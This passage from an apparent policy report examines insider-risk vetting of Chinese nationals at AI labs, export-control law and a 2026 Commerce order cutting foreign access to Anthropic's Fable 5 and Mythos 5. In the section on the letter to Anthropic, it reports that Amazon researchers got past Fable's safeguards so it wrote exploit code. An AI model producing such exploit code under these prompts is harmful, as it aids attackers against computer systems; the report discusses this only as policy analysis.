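William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology acquisition at Georgetown, responded within days in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026). They accept that Chinese intelligence services have a documented history of seeking such technology and that investigators should look into the matter. They add, "Reasonable scrutiny, however, is not a finding of compromise." An attempt to get close to an executive does not prove that any technology changed hands. They also warn against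 treating espionage, chip smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct as the same problem, because each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

Hannas has spent much of his career documenting Chinese technology theft, which gives the warning extra weight. The allegations are also awkward for people who associate insider risk with foreign engineers, because Huang is an American citizen and few people in the industry have access to more than he does. If the allegations are true, they support vetting people by what they can access, as long as companies include their own chief executives.

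### The China Initiative

The largest American attempt to find people stealing technology for China began in November 2018, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative. The Justice Department wanted to prosecute more trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. It also wanted to find "non-traditional collectors", its term for researchers in laboratories and universities who might pass technology to China.

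The department never defined what made something a China Initiative case and published no complete tally by charge. The best count comes from MIT Technology Review, whose reporters assembled a database in December 2021:

| Type of case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Including charges of trade secret theft or economic espionage | 19 |
| "Research integrity", mostly failing to disclose ties to China | 23 |
| Everything else, including hacking and illegal exports | 35 |
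| Total | 77 |

Nearly 90 percent of the 148 individual defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then. Some of the others were awaiting trial, and many of the accused hackers were in China, where American police could not arrest them, so the low conviction rate does not mean that juries acquitted the rest. No official breakdown compares conviction rates in spying and paperwork cases.

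The initiative did catch real spies. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, approached a GE Aviation engineer with flattery and money, not threats. He invited the engineer to give a paid talk at a Chinese university and then pressed him for technical details. GE Aviation and the FBI helped lure Xu to Belgium, and in 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage. He received a 20-year prison sentence.

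Other cases had more mixed results. A jury convicted Xiaoqing Zheng, a U.S. citizen who worked on turbines at another part of GE, of conspiring to commit economic espionage, but on several other charges it either acquitted him or could not agree. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*, he had sought funding from Chinese government bodies. He was sentenced to 24 months in prison.

The disclosure cases did the most damage to the initiative's reputation. According to AIP, which publishes science policy news, prosecutors saw concealed ties as part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where they alleged no theft. They charged Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian at the University of Tennessee, with defrauding NASA by hiding a post at a Beijing university. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. According to the law firm Arnold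 & Porter (2021), the judge found that NASA had received the research it paid for and that prosecutors could not show Hu knew its funding restriction applied to Chinese universities.

In January 2022 the Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor and naturalized American whom it had accused of hiding ties to China. A month later Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, ended the China Initiative. He said his review had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of racial bias. But grouping the cases under that name had fed a perception that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently, and scientists had become afraid to collaborate. Olsen moved the work into a broader program against hostile states, so trade secret prosecutions continued.

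Some of the department's most ambitious cases against Chinese companies also failed. A judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage in a case brought under the initiative, the Daily Journal reported. In July 2026 the department dropped a 15-year-old case against Chinese steel companies a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The department had accused the companies of stealing DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. But in 2014 a jury had convicted two people of selling DuPont's secrets, including Robert Maegerle, an American who had worked as an engineer at DuPont for 35 years.

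### Caseloads and convictions

FBI directors have usually described the problem by counting investigations. In January 2022, Christopher Wray said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was opening a new one about every 12 hours. At that rate the FBI would open about 730 a year, while the China Initiative produced 77 known cases in three years.

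The gap does not prove that the FBI was exaggerating. Counterintelligence agents often prefer to watch a suspect or warn a company, and a trial may force the government to reveal secrets. Some investigations concern hackers who will never appear in an American court. But an open investigation is only a suspicion, and officials who cite the total as a measure of theft are counting many people who may have done nothing. The former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026, as DiMolfetta reported, are well placed to judge whether American agencies are keeping up with China's efforts, but their testimony doesn't establish a rate of theft among Chinese employees either.

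The Justice Department has said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That is good evidence that China is the main destination for stolen technology, but the figure doesn't measure the defendants' citizenship. Maegerle would count toward it just as a PRC national would.

Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors immigration, has produced the closest thing to a measured rate of espionage. In 2021 he identified 1,485 people who had spied or committed related crimes on American soil between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them born abroad. Each year, a foreign-born resident had a one in 2.2 million chance of appearing in his count, compared with one in 13.1 million for someone born in the United States.

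A sixfold difference is serious evidence against the claim that foreign origin has no connection to espionage, but applying it to a lab would be a mistake. The government was the victim in most of the cases, and some involved illegal exports rather than stolen secrets. Nowrasteh also compared spies with the whole population, most of whom have no access to valuable secrets. Immigrants are heavily overrepresented among engineers with such access, so the difference between immigrant and native-born colleagues on the same team is probably smaller. His count could include only people who had been caught or identified.

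### Hidden cases and selective investigation

Public cases are a poor sample of thefts because they tend to miss the most skilled thieves. An employee who describes a training method to a handler over dinner leaves no upload for Google to find. If China's intelligence services are good at their work, the public record may badly understate how often they use PRC nationals. The record also understates ordinary theft between American companies, because employers often settle those cases in private.

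Investigators also distort the record by choosing where to look. Two groups of 1,000 engineers might each include ten thieves. If investigators examine half of the first group and one in 20 of the second, and recognize every thief they examine, they will find about five in the first and perhaps one or none in the second. The first group would then look about ten times as dangerous in court records, although the groups are identical. Officials who used those records to decide whom to investigate next would make the distortion worse.

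In 2018 the legal scholar Andrew Kim studied 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015. About 22 percent of those with Asian names were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, twice the share among those with Western names. One likely explanation is that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against Asian defendants. Cases with witnesses and documents overseas may also be harder to prove. Names are a crude way to classify people, which limits the comparison.

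In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that he also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had removed prospective jurors because of their Chinese descent, finding their other reasons credible. A defendant can be guilty even if investigators found him partly because of his national origin, but his conviction is then weaker evidence about other people from the same country.

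### Why most people a screen flags are innocent

Because theft is rare, even an excellent screen for insiders could flag mostly innocent employees. In a hypothetical lab with 2,000 employees, four are stealing secrets. If the screen catches three of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 1,996 employees, or about 100 people, only about 3 percent of the 103 suspects are guilty. The screen would also clear the fourth thief, along with about 1,900 innocent employees.

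A flag from such a screen is a reason to look again, not to fire someone, because a lab that acts on the first result will mostly punish people who did nothing. If the lab gave all 103 people a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would probably flag two of the three thieves and five of the 100 innocent people. An investigator can reasonably look closely at seven people, so a security team with time for a second and third look can use a crude first test.

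Nationality is a much worse test. If 300 of the 2,000 employees were PRC nationals and they were three times as likely to steal as their colleagues, then on average 1.4 of the four thieves would be PRC nationals. A lab that restricted all 300 would stop one or two thieves, miss two or three, and restrict about 299 innocent people. It would catch three of the four, as the first screen did, only if PRC nationals stole at 17 times the rate of everyone else. The public record comes nowhere near supporting that ratio, but so many cases are hidden that it can't be ruled out.

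### Hacking and distillation

Hackers can take an American lab's files from outside, and competitors can distill a model from its answers, so getting a lab's technology does not always require help from an employee.

| Route | What it is best for taking | Public evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Training methods, plans, know-how, and weights if access is loose | Ding's theft convictions; pending or unproven accusations |
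| Hacking | Internal messages, source code, weights | The 2023 break-in at OpenAI; attempts to trick its staff by email |
| Distillation | A model's skills and behavior, without its weights | Detailed accusations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Anthropic says the Chinese labs it accused of distillation in February 2026 had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, figures that Mahmood gave the House committee. It attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals, but it can see its own traffic, and other American labs report the same thing.

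Mahmood also argues that distillation may explain why Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, since independent work would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. That inference is weaker than the traffic figures, because Chinese labs also read published research, hire experienced people and do original work, and a lasting chip shortage could keep the gap fairly constant. A distilled model learns to imitate answers, but its makers do not learn how the Americans trained the original or what they plan to build next.

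Stolen weights would be worth more than any number of a model's answers, but the evidence is weakest for this kind of theft. Mahmood repeats a claim by the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal frontier models' weights. No public case confirms it. The known leaks are mundane. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan a week after the company began sharing it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model.

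Attackers can also combine these routes. Mahmood points out that an employee could tell hackers which server matters or help them hide their tracks. A lab worried about this has good reason to vet the people who run its systems. But MiniMax could have asked its 13 million questions no matter where Anthropic's employees were born.

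## Export controls on people and the June 2026 order

When an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled process to a Chinese colleague in the same office, U.S. law may treat the conversation as an export to China. This decades-old rule became urgent for AI labs on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used it to cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two newest models. Officials were worried about a weakness in a model's safeguards, and none of them publicly accused an employee of wrongdoing.

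### How an export rule reaches a desk in San Francisco

The deemed-export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian goods with possible military uses. The rule applies only to "technology" and source code, according to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024).

"Technology" means information that someone needs to develop, make or use a product. BIS keeps a list of controlled products and related technology. Most of what people discuss at an AI lab is not on the list, but it includes some methods for making advanced chips and some knowledge of how to build software that breaks into computers. Published research is exempt. A lab needs a license to share listed technology with a foreign colleague only if it would need one to send the same information to that colleague's home country. It might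 therefore need a license to show a Chinese citizen a document that it could show a Canadian without one.

A release happens when the colleague actually learns something, such as by reading a blueprint, hearing an explanation or practicing under guidance. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that being able to open a file is not one, because that ability alone reveals nothing. The rule also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs. An engineer from Shanghai may therefore need a license to read a program's source code but not to run the program.

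The rule does not cover permanent residents, as BIS guidance confirms. A lab may need a license to share technical information with a Chinese engineer, but once she has a green card, the lab can share it without one, even though her citizenship and her family in China have not changed. That makes sense in a law about sending technology abroad, since a permanent resident has settled in the United States.

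A lab that needs a license applies for one named employee. According to Just Security, the application includes the employee's résumé, and officials judge the risk that the technology will end up with someone else. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications too. The lab has to keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits for an answer.

Under BIS's standard conditions, an approved license lasts two years at most, and only while the employee's visa is valid. Her employer must record when she gets a green card, changes her visa status or leaves. Even before she starts work, the employer must certify in her work visa petition whether she will need such a license, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide to hiring at the New Mexico Consortium, a research organization.

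Exceptions in the EAR often let employers share certain technology with citizens of partner countries without applying for a license. No comparable exception covers China, which U.S. rules class as a national-security concern, so the employer of a Chinese engineer has to apply, though BIS may still approve.

There is almost no chance of a license for Chinese nationals under ITAR, the arms-export rules, because the State Department has a policy of denying them. The policy dates back to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, after which Congress suspended arms-export licenses for China.

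The two sets of rules also define Chinese nationality differently. ITAR counts every citizenship a person has ever held, while the EAR counts only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

| Employee in San Francisco | Export to which country under the EAR? | Under ITAR? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Chinese-born Canadian citizen on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
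| Indian citizen with British permanent residence, on a work visa | Britain | India and Britain |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not an export | Not an export |

An engineer who left Beijing for Toronto as a child and gave up Chinese citizenship years ago would count as Canadian under Commerce Department rules, but as both Canadian and Chinese under State Department rules.

### Model weights and model answers

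None of this settles whether an AI model is itself controlled technology. The Biden administration tried to answer that question for model weights in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited chip sales. The rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list under code 4E091. The Japanese company Timewell puts the threshold at about 10²⁶ training operations, more than almost any model had used at the time.

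The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, labs lost the only published rule under which they might need a license to share model weights.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguished three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its answers, and any use of it at all. He wrote about Anthropic's users and employees together, but which of the three the government controls matters most for a lab's staff.

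| What the government controls | Foreign staff affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The few who handle them | BIS gave up its only published rule on weights in 2025 |
| Answers | Anyone who receives controlled information | A lab cannot tell beforehand which answers qualify |
| Any use of the model | Nearly everyone without a green card or U.S. citizenship | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export |

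The argument for controlling a model's answers comes mainly from Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security. They note that export law defines controlled information by its content, not its origin. A drawing of a missile guidance system is equally useful to an enemy whether an engineer or a model produced it. They also argue that the company running the model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a lab might be liable even if an employee tricked the model into answering.

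The obvious objection is that models learn mostly from public text, and published information is exempt. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and that answering one person is not publication. The first argument is convincing, but the second is weaker because a private answer that repeats a textbook contains only information that is already public.

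If they are right about answers, labs already had a deemed-export problem before June 2026, but it concerned particular answers. Under the screening they propose, most foreign staff could keep using the models.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that use it to defend computer systems, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

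An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern on Friday, June 12.

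Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. BIS had used these letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He specifically included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times reprinted Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

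As his legal basis, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Bloomberg, he did not explain why these two models needed such restrictions.

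The June 2026 order almost certainly did not cover green-card holders. Lutnick's letter used the term "foreign person", which Harvard Law Review traces to the standard definition in the regulations, and that definition excludes permanent residents. The public, however, heard about a ban on "foreign nationals", the term in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which taken literally would include a Chinese citizen with a green card. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) and *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News) described the order too broadly, as reaching Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

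Anthropic turned off both models for all customers that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It knows much more about its own staff, since every American employer must check that new hires may legally work. In principle, it could have locked out only the foreign persons on its staff. Anthropic did not say in either statement whether American employees kept using the models internally.

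The order also affected other employers. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might need to control indirect use by its foreign staff, for example through a coding tool that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. A bank might have had to check which of its programmers held green cards before letting them use their usual coding tools.

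Much less is known about what happened inside Anthropic. NDTV, drawing on the New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models and that management's explanations to staff changed several times. One employee wrote, "Does anyone know what to believe?" The staff messages quoted in the report are about the order and the company's future, not about being foreign. No public figure shows how many employees lost access or how much work stopped. The number who lost access could have been large, since Katrina Mulligan estimated that about half of OpenAI's research team were not U.S. persons.

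### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers who questioned the order had a strong argument about customers and a weaker one about some of the staff.

A customer who types a question into Fable gets back text, while the model's weights, source code and design stay on a server. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

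The government could argue that a model is different because a competitor can distill it, but Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program a release of technology, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat one. The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be much easier, but it seems that changing the rule for that reason should be left to Congress or a published regulation.

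Lutnick might have avoided the problem by controlling particular answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, because a user plainly receives an answer. Instead, he required a license for the models themselves, without naming the controlled products that their answers would help build. He also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries to restrict everyone, regardless of country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

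Harvard Law Review suggests another defense for Anthropic, an exemption for software that is already widely available. This defense is hard to reconcile with the main argument, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic can hardly claim to have published it.

The government's case is stronger for an engineer who works directly with the weights. She can copy and study them, so giving her access is probably a release of technology, as a footnote in Harvard Law Review accepts. The government would still have to show that it could control these weights after abandoning its own rule on them, but the 2018 act's power to impose interim controls gives it a plausible argument. For a colleague who only types prompts into Mythos, the government's case is nearly as weak as for a customer, unless a particular answer contains controlled information.

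No court ruled on the order before it ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later, which probably left the company with little to sue over.

### How the order ended

Foreign employees got Mythos 5 back before Fable 5. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable remained restricted for four more days. During that time, a Chinese engineer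 at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a license to use Fable.

The passage Axios quotes makes no exception for Chinese citizens. Lutnick wrote that he had weighed the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. He may have received private assurances about staff, but no public account of the letter mentions vetting, separate teams or limits on particular nationalities. If officials had thought Chinese citizens at Anthropic were a serious danger to Mythos, they probably would not have restored access for all of them.

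On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions. He wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, including for deemed exports, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became publicly available again the next day. The restrictions had lasted 14 days for foreign staff using Mythos and 18 for those using Fable.

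In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports, citing a letter that Reuters saw, that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The published conditions all concerned the models and their misuse, and none required Anthropic to change whom it employed.

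### The case for the order and the case against it

The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same model with safeguards added. If those safeguards failed badly, foreign intelligence services could gain a powerful tool for breaking into computers. A normal rulemaking would have been far too slow, because a license requirement imposed months later would not take back what those services had learned. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, had little sympathy for a company that kept describing its product as a weapon, saying that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

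Supporters can also point to the order's results. Anthropic had kept the model on the market despite earlier requests from officials, but within 18 days of the letter it had strengthened the safeguards and promised closer cooperation on future releases. Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, though he wanted that power to come with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

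The evidence that this particular weakness was dangerous is much less convincing. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models, so officials could check. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

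More than 100 security experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. CEPA, a think tank, objected that American and British officials had reviewed Fable before its launch, and the government then disabled it with a legal tool meant for foreign adversaries. Some critics saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

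BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter shut a model down worldwide, yet an application to let one engineer see one controlled document would normally get a wider review. Kessler insisted that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. But when lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was another part of the department's job.

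The order is even harder to defend as a restriction on employees. It is reasonable to argue that they should be covered, because an Anthropic employee who can use Mythos without its usual limits does not need a jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to pressure that person than to bypass the safeguards. But the order barred a British safety researcher along with a Chinese one, and it did not apply to a Chinese citizen with a green card. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights might also lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

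Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using Anthropic's best models. He called the order "cartoonish". The government's concern about Fable may well have been sincere, but a temporary limit on the features that worried officials would have fitted that concern much better. Officials seem to have used a shipment control because it was the fastest option they had, and it covered foreign employees because the deemed-export rule has always applied to people as well as goods.

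### The rules in December 2026

Lutnick's letter came ten days after President Trump signed the June 2 executive order. Just Security, citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, reports that industry objections had kept a ban on foreign staff using frontier models out of the order. It is unclear which models that ban would have covered or whether it would have exempted green-card holders, but the letter imposed something close to it on one company.

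That weekend, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff on Slack that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also relays The Information's reporting, adds that OpenAI was still trying to work out what the letter meant for everyone else. Kwon's message suggests that the companies took the idea of a ban seriously, but it doesn't show that officials were still pursuing one.

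As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published any rule on which employees may use a frontier model or handle its weights. The June executive order set up a voluntary system for testing models before release, and the presidential memorandum from the same month offers only voluntary help with vetting. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable are no longer in effect.

The older rules still apply. A Chinese engineer on a work visa can generally use her lab's models and write code for them, but her employer needs a license before she receives technology that BIS controls for China. Her employer also has good reason under ITAR to keep her off weapons-related tests. The legal status of her work with model weights is less certain. BIS has no published entry for weights, but it has now claimed the power to control a model by letter.

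Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. When a Republican member suggested that Congress should look harder at the agency's policies, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His remark about BIS's tools makes the voluntary system sound less voluntary, and labs have no published standard for what would prompt another letter.

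BIS could publish a rule, and Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category on the control list to specify which technical abilities make a model a concern. The rule would apply to every lab and could treat employees separately from customers, for instance by letting foreign staff keep working under a technology control plan while BIS reviews their license applications. Without a rule, a new letter could again cover every foreign person on a lab's staff as soon as it arrives. A lab where half of the researchers are foreign persons would then have to apply for a license for each of them by name.

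## Whether splitting teams separates anything

A lab that fears another letter like Lutnick's could divide its staff in advance, either by keeping some engineers in a foreign office or by restricting access to sensitive work in its U.S. offices. It could then assure Washington that its secrets are safe and its Chinese researchers that they still have jobs. Whether this compromise works depends on what the lab wants to keep apart, because blocking access to files may not stop staff from discussing what is in them.

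Information can leave a team in four ways. People can copy files, including model weights. They can use their own login or a colleague's to get into a system they don't need for their work. They can ask an internal model questions and keep the answers. And they can pass on tacit knowledge by talking to colleagues or changing jobs.

Companies can split their staff in three main ways. An American company can have a team in China work on its systems, as Microsoft did. A Chinese-owned company can promise to keep its U.S. team apart from the parent, as TikTok did under ByteDance. Or an American company can divide a single U.S. office by nationality, as Anthropic would have had to do to keep using Mythos and Fable internally while the June order was in effect.

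The table rates a well-run version of each split. "Closed" means people on the wrong side of the barrier would have to break in or get help from someone on the other side. "Narrowed" means they can get less out or will leave a record, and "open" means the split makes little difference.

| Route | Team in China, American company | U.S. team, Chinese owner | U.S. office divided by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
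| Files and weights | Closed, if the team has no access to the systems that hold them | Narrowed | Closed for the excluded staff |
| Logins | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Answers from internal models | Closed if the team cannot use the models, otherwise narrowed | Open if the parent owns the model | Closed if the excluded staff cannot use the models, otherwise narrowed |
| Tacit knowledge | Open wherever the teams work together | Open | Open |

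Even where the table says "closed", the split does nothing about a thief on the permitted side.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department lets only U.S. citizens, U.S. nationals and permanent residents handle its sensitive data. Microsoft wanted to sell the department cloud computing, but many of the engineers who maintained its cloud worked in China, India and Europe. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the company had worked around the problem for nearly a decade.

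When a Pentagon system needed fixing, an engineer in China took on the job through an online ticket. An American with a security clearance, known as a "digital escort", picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the system. Some of the data on these systems directly supported military operations, though none of it was classified.

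The engineer never logged in, which in theory closed the routes through files and logins. But the engineer's commands ran with the escort's access, so the engineer was in effect using the escort's login under supervision. Many escorts could not follow what they were watching. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, and one contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, listing some technical skills as "nice to have". "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something harmful.

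The arrangement did even less to limit what the foreign staff could find out. Engineers cannot repair a system without learning how it works, and people involved had warned Microsoft that these staff were seeing details of the federal cloud that hackers could exploit.

Microsoft chose escorts largely because of cost. Pentagon officials had raised the possibility of hiring U.S. citizens to do the maintenance directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

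The case is strong evidence that the barrier was weak, but nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China abused the system. In August 2025, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers in China had compromised national security. As of July 2026, the department still would not tell ProPublica whether it had found anything.

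The Pentagon also could not easily check the barrier. Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts, but the security plan it submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on these systems within days of the first story. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access them. The rules his department issued in September were more lenient. According to ProPublica, they banned staff based in China but still allowed "personnel from non-adversarial countries" under escort. The escort must now understand the code, and a log must record each command and both people's countries of origin. An engineer in India can therefore still do the work, so the Pentagon seems to have decided that escorts are good enough for most countries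 but not for China.

### Location and citizenship

Congress put a version of the ban into the annual defense law in December 2025, and published accounts disagree about whether it applies by location or by citizenship. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located in certain nations", and ProPublica describes one on anyone based in China or another adversarial country. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a guide for contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries.

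The guide's wording closely follows an earlier proposal, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), which would have barred citizens of "foreign countries of concern" even under American supervision. GovWin IQ may have been describing an earlier draft, so the other two accounts are more likely to be right.

A ban based on location can exclude different employees than one based on citizenship. If Microsoft employs a U.S. citizen in Shanghai and a Chinese citizen with a green card in Redmond, Washington, a location ban would exclude only the American, while a citizenship ban would exclude only the Chinese citizen.

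Location is a better guide than nationality to who can be pressured directly. Chinese police can question an engineer in Shanghai, take her laptop or stop her from leaving, whatever passport she holds. They can't do that to an engineer in Redmond, although they may still be able to reach her family. Speaking about Microsoft's staff in China, Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who thinks Americans read too much into China's intelligence law, told ProPublica that it would be hard for any Chinese citizen or company to refuse a direct request from the security forces.

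Stefanik's proposal was also unusual in trying to control knowledge. It defined indirect access to include obtaining technical details about a system, such as its network layout or security protections, and it barred the same people from receiving any information about the system. The company might have been in breach if a Chinese citizen in Redmond had heard a colleague describe the Pentagon's network. A rule has to be that broad to cover tacit knowledge, but employers would find it very hard to enforce because they can log who opens a file but not who overhears a conversation.

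### Moving researchers out of China

Microsoft has run a research lab in Beijing since 1998 and in recent years has moved some of its AI staff out of China. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that it was transferring some of its top AI researchers to a new lab in Vancouver. The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* put the number at up to 40 and noted that Microsoft disputed the report, saying it would staff the lab from around the world.

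A larger round followed in May 2024. South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Microsoft had offered to relocate 700 to 800 people, most of them working on machine learning. Microsoft said the offer went to "a small number of employees" and that those who preferred to stay could keep their jobs. The Next Web's *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China* describes later job cuts in its cloud business there, when the company again offered some staff the chance to move abroad.

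These moves changed where people worked much more than whom they worked with. According to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023), Microsoft said the Vancouver lab would be "organizationally aligned" with the one in Beijing, and the aim was closer collaboration. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page still lists Vancouver as one of its locations, alongside Beijing and Shanghai.

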